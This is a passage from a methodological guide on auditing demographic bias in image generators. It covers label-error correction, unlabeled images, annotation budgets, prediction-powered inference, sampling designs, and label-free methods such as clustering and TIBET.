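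Suppose the classifier in the opening example mislabels 3% of outsiders in photographs but 5% in generated images. The observed share rises to 9.0%, and the correction, which assumes the 3% rate, lowers it only to 7.3%, still above the true 5%. If the classifier mislabels only 1% of outsiders in generated images, the observed share is 5.2%, and the correction makes the estimate worse by lowering it to 2.7%.

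Teo and colleagues compared the classifiers' error rates on photographs with those on generated images and considered the rates from photographs a good approximation. The two matched closely for StyleGAN2. For StyleSwin, the share of men whom ResNet-18 labelled as women doubled from 1.7% on photographs to 3.4% on generated images. This had little effect on the estimate because women made up 65.6% of the images, and the corrected share was 64.8%. For a group with a true share of 5%, the same change would have produced a corrected share of 6.8%. The test was also favourable because both generators had learned from the collection of celebrity photographs that the researchers used to measure the classifiers' accuracy.

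CLEAM's tests did not include race, and there are signs that racial error rates transfer less well from photographs to generated images. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, FairFace beat DeepFace at labelling race by 10 to 17 percentage points on photographs but by only 3 to 8 points on generated images, so the accuracy of at least one classifier must have differed between the two. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) reports that DeepFace had trouble with race in greyscale images, so its error rate could vary with how often a prompt or generator produces greyscale images. Teo and colleagues avoided this problem for gender by converting all of Stable Diffusion's images to greyscale, but doing so in an audit of race or skin tone would remove much of the evidence.

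Using one set of error rates for two generators can reverse their ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from language models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades from an AI judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's error rates differed between the models, with a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The same could happen if an auditor measured a classifier's error rates on one generator's sharp portraits and applied them to another's soft, painterly ones.

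Fiedler recommends measuring the rates separately for each model and reporting how much J differs. This can reveal large differences, but measuring small ones takes many labelled examples. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) simulated a classifier with a true-positive rate of 95% in one group and 90% in another. The smaller group made up a fifth of the data, and a fifth of each group were positive cases. Estimating the 5-point gap to within 1 point would take at least 96,000 labelled examples.

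An auditor can check a false-positive rate against the observed share without collecting more data. As long as J is positive, the rate can't be higher than the share of all images that received the label. In Mucher and colleagues' audit, Gemini labelled about 1.1% of the Imagen 4 Fast images as Black. Even if all those labels were wrong, the false-positive rate was only about 1.1%. An auditor who used a 3% rate measured on photographs would get a negative corrected share and could conclude that the rate doesn't apply to these images.

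### Images without a label

Missing labels need different treatment from wrong ones. Suppose annotators sort 100 images into 60 with light skin, 20 with dark skin and 20 unassigned. If the auditor drops the unassigned images, the share with dark skin is 20 out of 80, or 25%. But the share among all 100 images could be anywhere from 20%, if all the unassigned people have light skin, to 40%, if they all have dark skin. The auditor can't narrow that range from these labels without further assumptions.

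Dropping unlabeled images is harmless only if annotators fail to label the same fraction of people with light skin as with dark skin. Deep shadow could easily make dark skin harder to judge. If the 100 images showed 30 people with dark skin and 70 with light skin, and annotators couldn't label a third of the people with dark skin and a seventh of those with light skin, the counts would still be 60 light, 20 dark and 20 unlabeled.

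The bounds are wide, but they can still answer some questions. If the reference distribution is half dark-skinned, dark-skinned people are underrepresented in this sample no matter how the unassigned people are divided. If the reference is 30%, the labels can't show whether they are over- or underrepresented. In the earlier audit where raters marked 46% of psychiatrists "other or unknown", the bounds could be up to 46 points wide. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. With 100 images, it extends the range of 20% to 40% to roughly 13% to 50%.

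A third option is to give each unassigned image a probability of belonging to each group. If the 20 images have an average 40% chance of showing dark skin, they add 8 people to the dark-skin count, and the dark-skin share is 28%.

| Treatment of the 20 unassigned images | Dark share | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 25% | They divide like the labelled images |
| Bound them | 20% to 40% | Nothing about how they divide |
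| Use probabilities | 28% | The probabilities are right for these images |

A single figure is easier to use than a range, but it is justified only if the probabilities behind it are accurate. Bounds are the safer default when nobody has checked those probabilities.

### Probabilities instead of labels

Auditors can also use probabilities for every image instead of single labels, which discard information. A face with a 60% chance of being White and a 40% chance of being Latino then adds 0.6 to the White total and 0.4 to the Latino total.

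The probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the faces given a 40% probability of being Latino are Latino. Calibration depends on how common the group is. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on photographs of which half show members of a group, and it gives a certain kind of face a 40% probability of membership. If the group makes up only 5% of a generator's output and its members look the same as in the photographs, the correct probability for such a face is about 3.4%. Averaging the original probabilities would greatly overestimate the group's share.

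Yeste and Rosso (2026) compared these methods in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, using 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Experts had labelled the sentences for 19 values, such as security and achievement. The results don't transfer directly to images, but the statistical problem is the same.

| Method | Total number of values found | Differences between manifestos and news |
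|---|---|---|
| Count labels at the default threshold | 39% too low | 0.72 times the true size |
| Average calibrated probabilities | Correct | 0.66 times |
| Correct the counts or probabilities with shared error rates | Within 4% | 2.6 to 3.9 times |

The shared correction exaggerated the differences because the classifier's error rates differed between the two kinds of text. For one value, it wrongly flagged 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that lacked the value but only 2.8% of the news sentences that lacked it. In an image audit, calibrated probabilities might give the right overall share of Black people but still understate the difference between pictures of lawyers and pictures of felons.

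Auditors who study perceived attributes still have a reason to use probabilities. Yeste and Rosso cite Card and Smith, who found that averaging calibrated probabilities gave better estimates of shares than corrected counts when annotators judged a text from its words alone. Viewers likewise judge perceived race only from the picture. It may be more reasonable to assume that viewers will judge the same picture in the same way than to assume that a classifier will mislabel Latino people at the same rates in two sets of images.

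### When people disagree

The correction formula treats the human label as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues explicitly assume that annotators agree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements. Trained annotators often disagree about race and skin tone, and correcting the classifier can't remove that disagreement.

Suppose one annotator sees 100 Latino people in 1,000 images and another sees 150, and neither is necessarily wrong. An auditor who measures the classifier's errors against the first annotator's labels will get a corrected share near 10%, and one who uses the second's will get about 15%. Labelling more images narrows the interval around each figure but leaves the 5-point gap between them.

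One solution is to define a group's share as the proportion of viewers who would assign a face to that group, averaged over all faces. With these two annotators the share is 12.5%, and a face they disagree on counts as half. Auditors can still publish each annotator's figure to show how much the share depends on the viewer, which a majority vote followed by a correction would hide.

The distinction also affects what an auditor should do next, because a better classifier can reduce errors only on faces that nearly everyone sees the same way. When viewers disagree about a face, the classifier can at best predict how their answers will split.

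### A group that never appears

In Balestri's audit, DeepFace labelled none of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image's 1,600 people as Black. The generator may still sometimes draw Black people for these prompts. If the labels are right and the true share is p, the chance of no Black people in 1,600 images is (1 − p)^1600. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.19%, so the 95% upper limit on the share is near 0.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of images gives a quick approximation of this limit.

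That limit applies to Balestri's four prompts combined. For any one of them, with 400 images, it is about 0.75%.

If DeepFace finds only 60% of the Black people in such images, the upper limit on their share rises from 0.19% to 0.31%. A true share of 1% would be compatible with the result only if DeepFace missed more than four in five of them. That is possible in principle, and a person could check by looking through the images for anyone it missed. DeepFace never labeled anyone as Black, so false positives are not a concern here.

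### What to report for each group

For each group, an auditor should publish the raw count next to any corrected share, along with the error rates and the number of hand-labelled images used to estimate them. The entry for the opening example might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Images generated | 10,000 |
| Labelled Middle Eastern | 710 (7.1%) |
| Unassigned | None |
| True-positive rate | 85 of 100 hand-labelled people in the group |
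| False-positive rate | 12 of 400 hand-labelled people outside it |
| Source of the rates | Images from the same generator and prompts |
| Corrected share | 5.0% |
| 95% interval | 2.6% to 6.9%, including uncertainty in the rates |

The entry should also say who supplied the hand labels and how often they agreed. If some images are unassigned, it should give their number and the lowest and highest share each group could have, depending on where those images belong. With several groups, the auditor should publish the whole confusion matrix as counts, because percentages don't show how few people some cells contain.

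The corrected figure may be further from the truth than the raw one if J is close to zero, or if the group is rare and the rates come only from photographs. In these cases, the auditor can report the raw count without correcting it and say that the labels are too unreliable to estimate the group's share.

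## Spending a limited annotation budget

The sample entry above relies on 500 hand-labelled images to correct the count for one group. Checking every axis, prompt and generator in this way soon becomes expensive. The number of human labels an audit needs is

labels = prompts × images per prompt × models × axes × annotators

and multiplying it by the time per label and the hourly wage gives the cost. Take an audit with 3,217 prompts, 200 images per prompt and five models, the size of Girrbach and colleagues' gender audit. It has 3,217,000 images, so three annotators would have to supply 9.65 million labels for each axis. At an assumed ten seconds per label, that is about 26,800 hours of work. At $12 an hour, the average wage Naik and Nushi aimed to pay, it costs about $320,000 per axis.

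Annotating gender, race and skin tone together would cost nearly $1 million. If judging a cultural scene takes two minutes, annotating culture alone would cost $3.9 million. These figures exclude platform fees and the cost of generating the images.

### What each saving hides

The table shows what happens to the $320,000 when an auditor cuts one part of the design and leaves the rest alone.

| Cut | New cost per axis | What the audit can no longer show |
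|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts instead of 3,217 | $10,000 | Skews in the jobs, objects and places left out |
| 50 images per prompt instead of 200 | $80,000 | Small groups within a prompt |
| One model instead of five | $64,000 | Differences between generators |
| One annotator instead of three | $107,000 | How often viewers disagree |

Dropping an axis saves the whole $320,000 but leaves that axis unmeasured, as happened with skin colour for most of ENTIGEN's prompts.

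Naik and Nushi limited human labelling by collecting only 50 images per prompt when people did it, compared with 250 when a machine did. They found no Black people in DALL-E 2's images of most occupations, but finding none in 50 images only shows that the true share is probably below 6%. About 6% of US physicians are Black, so a zero for a single occupation is weak evidence of under-representation. Zeros across most occupations are much stronger evidence, because if the true share were 6% in every occupation, only about one occupation in 22 would show no Black people in 50 images.

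They also dropped prompts whose images were hard to label. For example, "a truck driver" tended to produce trucks without people, and photographers appeared with cameras in front of their faces. Dropping these prompts saves money, but the remaining jobs may not be typical of the full list.

Using fewer annotators per image is often the least harmful way to save labels. Suppose two annotators agree on group membership with a kappa of 0.7, and the total number of labels is fixed. Collecting three labels per image then makes the confidence interval for the group's share about 1.5 times as wide as collecting one label each for three times as many images, because the second and third labels mostly repeat the first. But an audit with one label per image can't measure disagreement, so a sensible compromise is to collect one label for most images and three for a random subset.

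Another way to save is to do without human annotators. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used open-source evaluation code to cover more models than most teams could afford to evaluate by hand. The paper counts about 56,240 text-to-image models on the sharing site Hugging Face, so nobody will audit more than a small fraction of them with human labels.

### How many images a share needs

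To estimate a share p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

labelled images. For a share near 50% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 384. The same margin would be useless for a group with a 3% share, so it is more helpful to fix the margin as a fraction of the share. If the margin is one fifth of the share, the formula becomes n = 96 × (1 − p)/p.

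| True share | Margin | Images needed | Expected number in 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 96 | 100 |
| 14% | 2.8 points | 590 | 28 |
| 6% | 1.2 points | 1,500 | 12 |
| 3% | 0.6 points | 3,100 | 6 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 9,500 | 2 |

Combinations of groups quickly become rare. If 30% of a generator's doctors are women and 10% of those women have dark skin, dark-skinned women make up 3% of the images. An auditor would need 3,100 images of doctors to measure that share with the precision in the table. Having three annotators label them for gender and skin tone would cost about $620. For 100 professions and five models, the cost would be $310,000, nearly as much as the huge single-axis audit. Comparing two professions would take about twice as many images of each to get the same margin of error on the difference.

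The formula applies to one prompt. The precision of an average over many prompts, such as the share of women across all professions, also depends on how the images are divided among the prompts, because images from the same prompt resemble each other. If half the variation in gender lies between prompts, 200 images from each of 15 professions provide about as much information about the average as 30 unrelated images. Ten images from each of 300 professions require the same 3,000 labels but provide as much information as about 545 unrelated images. Ten images are far too few to report on any single profession, though, so the auditor has to decide in advance whether to spend the budget on estimating the average or on reporting on individual professions.

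### Correcting a machine with a random sample

Machine labels are biased but cheap enough to supplement the few human labels an auditor can afford. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the two into an estimate free of the machine's bias. Suppose an auditor has 15,000 images from one generator and can afford human labels for 300.

1. Label everything by machine. The classifier puts 18% of the 15,000 images in the group.
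2. Pick 300 images at random and have people label them without seeing the machine's labels. People put 42 in the group and the machine puts 54. The machine has wrongly added 18 images and missed 6.
3. Calculate the average difference between the human and machine labels, which is (6 − 18)/300, or −4 percentage points.
4. Add this to the machine's share of all the images. The estimate is 14%.

The margin of error combines the uncertainty from both sets of images:

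margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 300 + variance of the machine labels / 15,000)

Here the variances are 0.0784 and 0.1476, and the margin is 3.2 points. The 300 human labels alone would also have given 14%, but with a margin of 3.9 points. About 96% of the remaining variance comes from the first term, so generating more images would hardly help.

The method needs no assumptions about how accurate the classifier is. It also avoids the main weakness of the confusion-matrix correction, which is that the error rates often come from other images. It does need a random sample of the images under audit and a classifier that was not trained or adjusted on those 300 labels.

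Without the machine in this example, people would have to label about 444 images to reach a margin of 3.2 points, so using it saves only 144 images, or $14 at the wages above. The method becomes worthwhile when an audit needs separate estimates for many prompts, or when each label takes a knowledgeable person several minutes.

The formula can give too narrow a margin for small groups, because it relies on an approximation that fails when the sample contains few or no errors. Suppose the machine puts 1.1% of the images in a group and its labels match people's on all 300 sampled images. The formula then gives a margin of less than 0.2 points. But a sample of 300 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of 1%, and if all those errors were images the machine wrongly left out of the group, the true share would be nearly double the estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give more cautious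 intervals that don't rely on this approximation.

### Why the gain is smallest for the hardest labels

If the machine is poor, the basic method can do worse than human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the machine's labels a weight, λ:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (machine share of all images − machine share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the machine. The best weight is

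λ = covariance of human and machine labels / [(1 + n/N) × variance of the machine labels]

where n is the number of human labels and N the number of machine-labelled images. In the example λ is 0.63, and the margin falls from 3.2 to 2.8 points. With the best weight, the variance is that of the human labels alone multiplied by 1 − r²/(1 + n/N), where r is the correlation between human and machine labels. A correlation of 0.9 removes about four fifths of the variance, and a correlation of 0.3 removes less than a tenth.

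The table applies this to three classifiers, for a group with a true share of 14%. The middle row is the classifier from the example.

| Members found | Outsiders wrongly added | Basic margin | Margin with best weight | Human labels that 300 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | 2,770 |
| 86% | 7% | 3.2 points | 2.8 points | 595 |
| 65% | 20% | 5.2 points | 3.7 points | 342 |

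With the best classifier, 300 labels give the same precision as 2,770 labels alone. Gender classifiers can come close to this on clear portraits. The worst classifier adds the equivalent of 42 labels, and without the weight it would have widened the margin from 3.9 points to 5.2. Hispanic labels are probably closer to this worst case. Their kappa in Mucher and colleagues' audit was 0.46, and a correlation that low would make 300 labels equivalent to about 380.

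So the method saves most on gender, which is already cheap to measure, and least on the axes where auditors most need help.

### Fairness audits of predictive classifiers

Related methods come from audits of systems that predict, for example, who has depression or who will repay a loan. These audits test whether the predictions are equally accurate for different groups.

Ji and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method to reduce the number of labels needed, which was 96,000 in their simulated example. They use a few labelled cases to fit a curve for each group that turns the classifier's scores into calibrated probabilities. The curves share information, so the curve for a group with few labels also draws on data from the other groups. The probabilities then stand in for the missing labels.

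They tested this on six datasets with four types of classifier. In all 40 combinations they list, using ten labelled cases, the estimated difference in accuracy between groups was closer to the truth than an estimate from the labels alone. For one neural network predicting income, the average error in the estimated gap between racial groups fell from 16.5 percentage points to 3.9.

The curve's fixed shape is a weakness. If the shape is wrong, more labels narrow the interval without moving it to the right place. Ji and colleagues noticed that their intervals became overconfident as the number of labels grew. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) reports a simulation with 400 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled cases in which the method's 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, that fell to less than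 40%.

Gao and Gronsbell replace the fixed curve with a more flexible regression that predicts the missing outcomes from the classifier's score and other facts about each person. They designed the method so that its estimate approaches the true value as labels accumulate, even if the regression is wrong. They applied it to a system that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, with labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. The regression could also use age, sex, marital status and insurance type. Compared with using the labels alone, the method reduced the variance of the estimated differences between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5%, about the same reduction as increasing the number of labels from 872 to 1,540. Neither estimate showed a significant difference between the groups.

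That gain is useful when one summary can take ten minutes to label, but an image audit can't copy the method directly. The hospital data recorded every patient's race and was missing labels for depression, whereas an image audit is missing the group labels themselves. An auditor could still use extra information to predict missing labels, such as predicting perceived race from the classifier's score together with the prompt and the generator. The method also needs enough labels in every group. When Gao and Gronsbell simulated only 100 labels, with about 40 in the smallest group, the intervals became less reliable.

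Nobody seems to have used prediction-powered or semi-supervised methods to measure demographic bias in image generators yet. Technical difficulty is unlikely to be the reason, since the basic calculation can be done in a spreadsheet. The closest work is *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026), which combines machine ratings with about 18,000 human comparisons of images from four generators. It measures how well the images match their prompts and doesn't consider who appears in them.

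### Choosing which images people label

So far the 300 images have been a simple random sample. An auditor can do better by using the machine's labels to decide which images people see. In the example, the machine puts 2,700 of the 15,000 images in the group and 12,300 outside it. People would agree with about two thirds of the positive labels and would find that about 2.4% of the other images also belong in the group. The auditor can sample from each part separately and weight each result by the size of its part.

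| Use of 300 human labels | Margin |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample, no machine | 3.9 points |
| Random sample with the basic correction | 3.2 points |
| Random sample with the best weight | 2.8 points |
| 54 positives and 246 negatives | 2.8 points |
| 120 positives and 180 negatives | 2.4 points |
| 250 positives and 50 negatives | 3.7 points |

Sampling each part in proportion to its size (54 and 246) does as well as the best weighted correction, with simpler arithmetic. Labelling more of the positives helps because people in that group are less predictable, but concentrating on them too heavily loses nearly all the gain. With only 50 negatives, the sample would contain no missed members about 30% of the time, and the estimate would then be about 12% instead of 14%.

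*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result with real data on language models, using three collections of human preferences and the answers of 19 question-answering systems. People had already labelled everything, so the researchers could hide most labels and check how well each method recovered the full result. They sorted the items into ten bins by machine score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size and averaged the human labels. Adding the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%, which would narrow an interval by less than 3%.

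Liu and colleagues found that unequal sampling helped with some data but increased the error where the machine was confident and people's answers still varied. They also tried using a first batch of labels to decide where to collect the rest. A cautious version of this reduced the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight tests on preferences. Even for the 19 systems, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling, which is good advice for image audits too.

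Correcting within parts of the data still makes sense if the machine's accuracy varies between them. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) give each part its own weight λ and prove that, with large samples, the confidence interval for an average is no wider than with a single weight. An image auditor could treat each generator as a separate part, since a classifier's error rates can differ between generators.

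Active sampling goes further and chooses image by image. Fisch and colleagues describe a version that sends people the images the classifier is least confident about, then corrects for the uneven selection by weighting, so an image with a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times. Confident mistakes can make the estimate unstable. Suppose a classifier is sure that nearly every image shows no Black people, and each of those images has a one-in-100 chance of a human check. If a check found one person the classifier had missed, that person would count as 100, raising the group's estimated share of 15,000 images by 0.7 percentage points. For a group with a share of 1%, the estimate would depend on whether the checks happened to find a few missed people.

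*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a related method that aims to label every image accurately instead of estimating a share. People first check a sample to find out how often the machine is wrong at each level of confidence. The method then sets a confidence threshold, keeps the machine's labels above it, and sends the other images to people. The user sets a limit, such as 5% wrong labels, and the method stays within it with a chosen probability.

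That guarantee covers the dataset as a whole, so it may not protect rare groups. If a group makes up 4% of the images, a classifier could mislabel every member and still keep the total error below 5%. The confidence scores can also be less reliable for some groups than others. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model assigns high confidence to wrong labels for one group and low confidence to correct labels for another, so all the human labeling goes to the group that was already labeled correctly. They propose adjusting the scores separately for each cluster of data. In an image audit, the clusters would have to be based on something the auditor already knows, such as the prompt or generator, because the depicted groups are still uncertain.

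### Checking a few hundred images

Many auditors already pay people to label a few hundred images, but use those labels only to validate the machine. They report the agreement rate and then trust the machine's labels on all the other images. In the example with 15,000 images, the machine's labels match the human labels on 276 of 300, or 92%. An auditor who relied on the machine's labels would report a share of 18%, with a margin of 0.6 points for sampling error. That interval, 17.4% to 18.6%, lies well above the better estimate of 14%. The auditor could have used the same 300 human labels to correct the figure at no extra cost.

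This works only if the auditor knows how the sample was drawn. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026), a test of image models' reasoning, had three people check 440 outputs, with equal numbers from each task, condition and model. The raters didn't see the automatic score, one another's answers or which model had made the image. These are good precautions for any audit. Because the sample was balanced rather than random, a correction based on it would have to weight each part by its share of the full set. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, records the range of machine scores each checked image came from and how many images it took from each range, so other researchers can work out the weights.

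A sample can also validate a classifier for some groups and leave others untested. Naik and Nushi could check FairFace only on Black and White people, but they used it on prompts that named other races. For "a Middle Eastern special ed teacher", they report that 21% of Stable Diffusion's images showed Indian people and treat this as the generator's failure to follow the prompt. FairFace often labels Middle Eastern faces as Indian, so the classifier may have caused part of that result. About 52 of the 250 images for the prompt received the Indian label, and three people could have checked all 52 for about $5.

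## Audits that do not label individual people

Labels cost money and are often wrong, so some auditors try to measure bias without assigning each depicted person to a group. They can cluster images that look alike, measure how similar the images in a set are, or have people compare whole sets. All of these methods lose some information, and auditors tend to end up using group labels at a later step.

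### Clustering by appearance

Like other critics of racial labelling, Luccioni and colleagues object to assigning identities by appearance, so they designed the four-step method in *Stable Bias* to avoid this.

1. Generate reference images with named identities. The researchers combined 17 ethnicity options with four gender options in prompts such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work". The 68 prompts produced 2,040 images from DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion.
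2. Turn each image into a vector. They used a vision-language model prompted with a question about the person's appearance, so that the vector would reflect the person more than the background.
3. Sort the vectors into 24 clusters of similar images.
4. Generate images for 146 professions without naming a gender or ethnicity, and assign each image to one of the clusters.

The auditor only compares how often each cluster appears in the two models' images of laboratory technicians, so nobody has to decide whether a particular technician is Black. Cluster 4 was twice as common in DALL-E 2's images as in Stable Diffusion's, and none of DALL-E 2's images were in cluster 1.

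To interpret those results, the auditor needs to know who is in each cluster. Luccioni and colleagues describe each cluster by the phrases that appeared most often in the prompts for its reference images. The table shows five of the clusters.

| Cluster | Most common ethnicity wording | Most common gender wording | Share of profession images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Caucasian, White, none given, Latinx | none given, man | 40.1% |
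| 15 | White, Caucasian, none given, First Nation | woman, non-binary | 12.6% |
| 22 | Southeast Asian, Black, Indigenous, Multiracial | none given, man | 3.1% |
| 1 | Black, African American, Multiracial, none given | woman, non-binary | 2.7% |
| 3 | Black, African American, Multiracial, Pacific Islander | man, none given | 1.9% |

To compare the images with US labour statistics, the researchers reintroduced group names, but applied them to clusters instead of people. They counted a cluster as Black if "Black" was among its top four ethnicity phrases. Cluster 22 therefore counts as Black even though "Southeast Asian" comes first, and it contains more profession images than either cluster 1 or cluster 3. The resulting figure is thus not the share of people whom viewers would see as Black.

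Clustering can still reveal large differences between generators. In the fifth of professions with the most Black workers, 22.1% of the workforce is Black. The Black clusters contained 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images for those jobs but only 4.5% of DALL-E 2's. DALL-E 2's share was nearly the same, 3.9%, in the fifth of professions with the fewest Black workers.

The method also relies on how the generators depict each identity. Luccioni and colleagues noticed many stereotypical Native American headdresses in the images. If the reference images for Native American people mostly show headdresses, a picture of a Native American accountant in a suit will probably end up in another cluster.

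They also had an automatic captioning program describe the images without giving it a list of labels. About 98% of the captions still contained a gendered word such as "man" or "woman", and none used "non-binary".

### How alike the people look

Another of the team's tools averages all the faces for a profession into one picture. A blurry average means that the faces varied, and a sharp one means that they looked alike. Mucher and colleagues measured this kind of sameness in their audit of jobs, places and surnames. They turned each image into two vectors, one for its overall appearance and one for the face, and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of images, which is higher for images that look more alike. For each group, they then calculated

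homogeneity gap = average similarity within the group − average similarity to images outside it

If pairs of faces within a group have an average similarity of 0.30, and pairs with one face from outside the group average 0.19, the gap is 0.11. Group shares alone would not show this gap.

In all three generators, images that Gemini had labelled Black resembled one another more than images in the other racial groups did. Flux Schnell had the most varied faces overall, but its gap in facial similarity for Black people was 0.110. For Asian people, Stable Diffusion's gap was 0.088 for overall appearance and 0.065 for faces. Mucher and colleagues take this difference as a sign of repeated style more than repeated faces. That is plausible, but the appearance and face vectors come from different networks, and their similarity scales may not match.

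Darker-skinned faces also resembled one another more than lighter-skinned faces did in all three generators. The difference was largest for Imagen 4 Fast, where faces with a lightness (L*) below 40 had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for those between 40 and 55. But only 40 of Imagen's images were that dark, so a few prompts that produced near-identical faces could account for much of the average, even though it covers 780 pairs. Flux Schnell showed a smaller difference, with an average of 0.342 for its darkest faces and 0.251 for its lightest.

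The way the sets were formed may explain part of this. Gemini labelled most of the people with a lightness below 40 as Black, while the lighter sets probably mix several racial groups. People in one group share some features, so the darkest set could look more uniform even if the generator drew every group with equal variety. The face network might also be worse at telling dark-skinned faces apart. Repeating the measurement on photographs of different real people, with sets matched for race and gender, would help separate these explanations.

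The homogeneity gap depends on labels, because Gemini's labels formed the racial sets and measured lightness formed the skin-tone sets. If Gemini labels only the most typical Black faces as Black, that set will look uniform because of the classifier.

Auditors can avoid labeling individual people by grouping images by prompt. Imagen's images of people named Nguyen had a gap of 0.239, one of the highest that Mucher and colleagues report. But an accurate generator would draw mostly Asian people for that surname, so some of the gap is expected. Without labels, the auditor also can't tell who the similar-looking people are.

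### Choosing the more diverse set

People can also judge diversity directly if they see several images at once. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 2 to produce a more even mix of skin tones, using a classifier's output as the reward. They then showed annotators two sets of six images made from the same prompt and asked which set had more diverse skin tones. This tests whether the training made the images look more diverse to people or only increased the classifier-based reward.

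Judging images one at a time would miss an imbalance in skin tones across them. When Zhang and colleagues trained the generator only to make individual images that people would like, their skin-tone imbalance score rose from 0.567 to 0.659. The score is 0 when four tone groups have equal shares and 0.87 when everyone is in one group. Training for skin-tone diversity lowered the score to 0.479.

Comparing sets of images costs less than labelling each image because one answer covers 12 images. Suppose an auditor compares two generators on 100 prompts and pays annotators $12 an hour. Labelling all 1,200 images at ten seconds each would cost $40 per annotator, while making 100 comparisons at 20 seconds each would cost about $7.

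Annotators' choices between image sets rank the generators but don't measure any group's share. An annotator would choose a set of three light-skinned and three dark-skinned doctors over a set split five to one, whichever group had the five, so the auditor couldn't tell which group was underrepresented. One set also wins even when both are badly skewed. A generator that wins 80% of comparisons might be slightly better or much better on most prompts.

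Comparisons between small sets of images are noisy. Suppose one generator draws dark-skinned people half the time and another does so 20% of the time. With six images each, the first generator's set would be closer to an even split about 64% of the time, the second's would be closer about 13% of the time, and they would tie otherwise. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence, but 100 prompts are enough to rank the two generators.

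The annotators still have to perceive skin tone, even though they don't record it for each person, and they need a standard for judging diversity. Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to look for a balance of light and dark skin, which made equal shares the standard. An annotator who instead wanted the images to match a country's population might choose the other set.

### Letting a language model propose the axes

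In all these audits, the researchers decided in advance which biases to look for. *TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) instead used a language model to suggest possible biases for each prompt. For each suggested bias, the model also wrote altered prompts, such as "a female doctor" and "a male doctor" for gender. The image generator then produced 48 images for every prompt, original and altered.

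A vision-language model answers questions about every image, and a program counts the words in its answers. The similarity between the original set and an altered set is

similarity = sum of the smaller counts / sum of the larger counts

Suppose the 48 original images of doctors show 40 men and 8 women, and each altered set shows only the gender named in the prompt. If gender were the only question, the similarity to the male set would be 40/56, or 0.71, and the similarity to the female set would be 8/88, or 0.09. TIBET's bias score, which measures how unequal these similarities are, would be 0.62. The score ranges from 0, when the similarities are equal, to 1, when the original set matches one altered set completely and the others not at all.

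The vision-language model labels each person's gender in the process. Chinchure and colleagues also tested a version that skips the questions and compares the images' CLIP vectors directly. Avoiding labels this way made the results much less useful, as the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with people's ratings of bias in sets of ten images, compared with 0.51 for the question-based version.

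To test the proposals, the team showed online workers ten possible axes for each of 100 prompts, some from the language model and the rest chosen at random. The workers agreed with 90% of the model's proposals, but the model had proposed only 54% of the axes they considered relevant. For common social biases, such as gender and age, it had proposed 87%. Because the workers could only choose from the list, the test may have missed other gaps. They also judged which biases a prompt might cause, not whether the images showed them.

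In *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025), Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues had four experts in AI, media ethics and related fields look for biases in Stable Diffusion 3's images. The experts typed a concept into a tool called ViBEx, which used CLIP to estimate whether the concept was more closely associated with, for example, women or men. The experts listed 24 possible biases, and TIBET's proposed axes covered half of them. TIBET missed "happy" and "bright colors", probably because its language model proposes axes from the prompt alone, before any images are generated.

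### How errors carry through

*OpenBias* (2024) has a language model read a collection of captions and propose biases, with questions and possible answers for each. According to the survey *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a vision-language model then picks one of the answers for every generated image. OpenBias therefore labels images too, using groups that a language model chose. If the proposed answers for ethnicity left out Latino people, the vision-language model would have to put them in another group, and the mistake would not be visible in the published shares. The language model may also propose irrelevant biases. If it fails to propose a relevant one, no later step measures it, and readers may assume that bias is absent.

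*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a caption about a person holding a hot dog with onions. OpenBias proposed questions about the person's gender, age and activity, but the generated images didn't show a person. *GradBias* (2024), a follow-up to OpenBias, reports that OpenBias agrees closely with human judgement and with methods that use fixed lists of biases. Both findings can be true, because OpenBias may work well on portraits but fail when the images leave out the person in the caption.

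The vision-language model adds its own errors. Chinchure and colleagues estimated that theirs answered 18% of questions wrongly. In a simulation, errors at that rate changed the similarity scores by about 5% and the bias scores by about 13%. But the simulated errors were independent from image to image, so many cancelled out, whereas real errors often go in the same direction.

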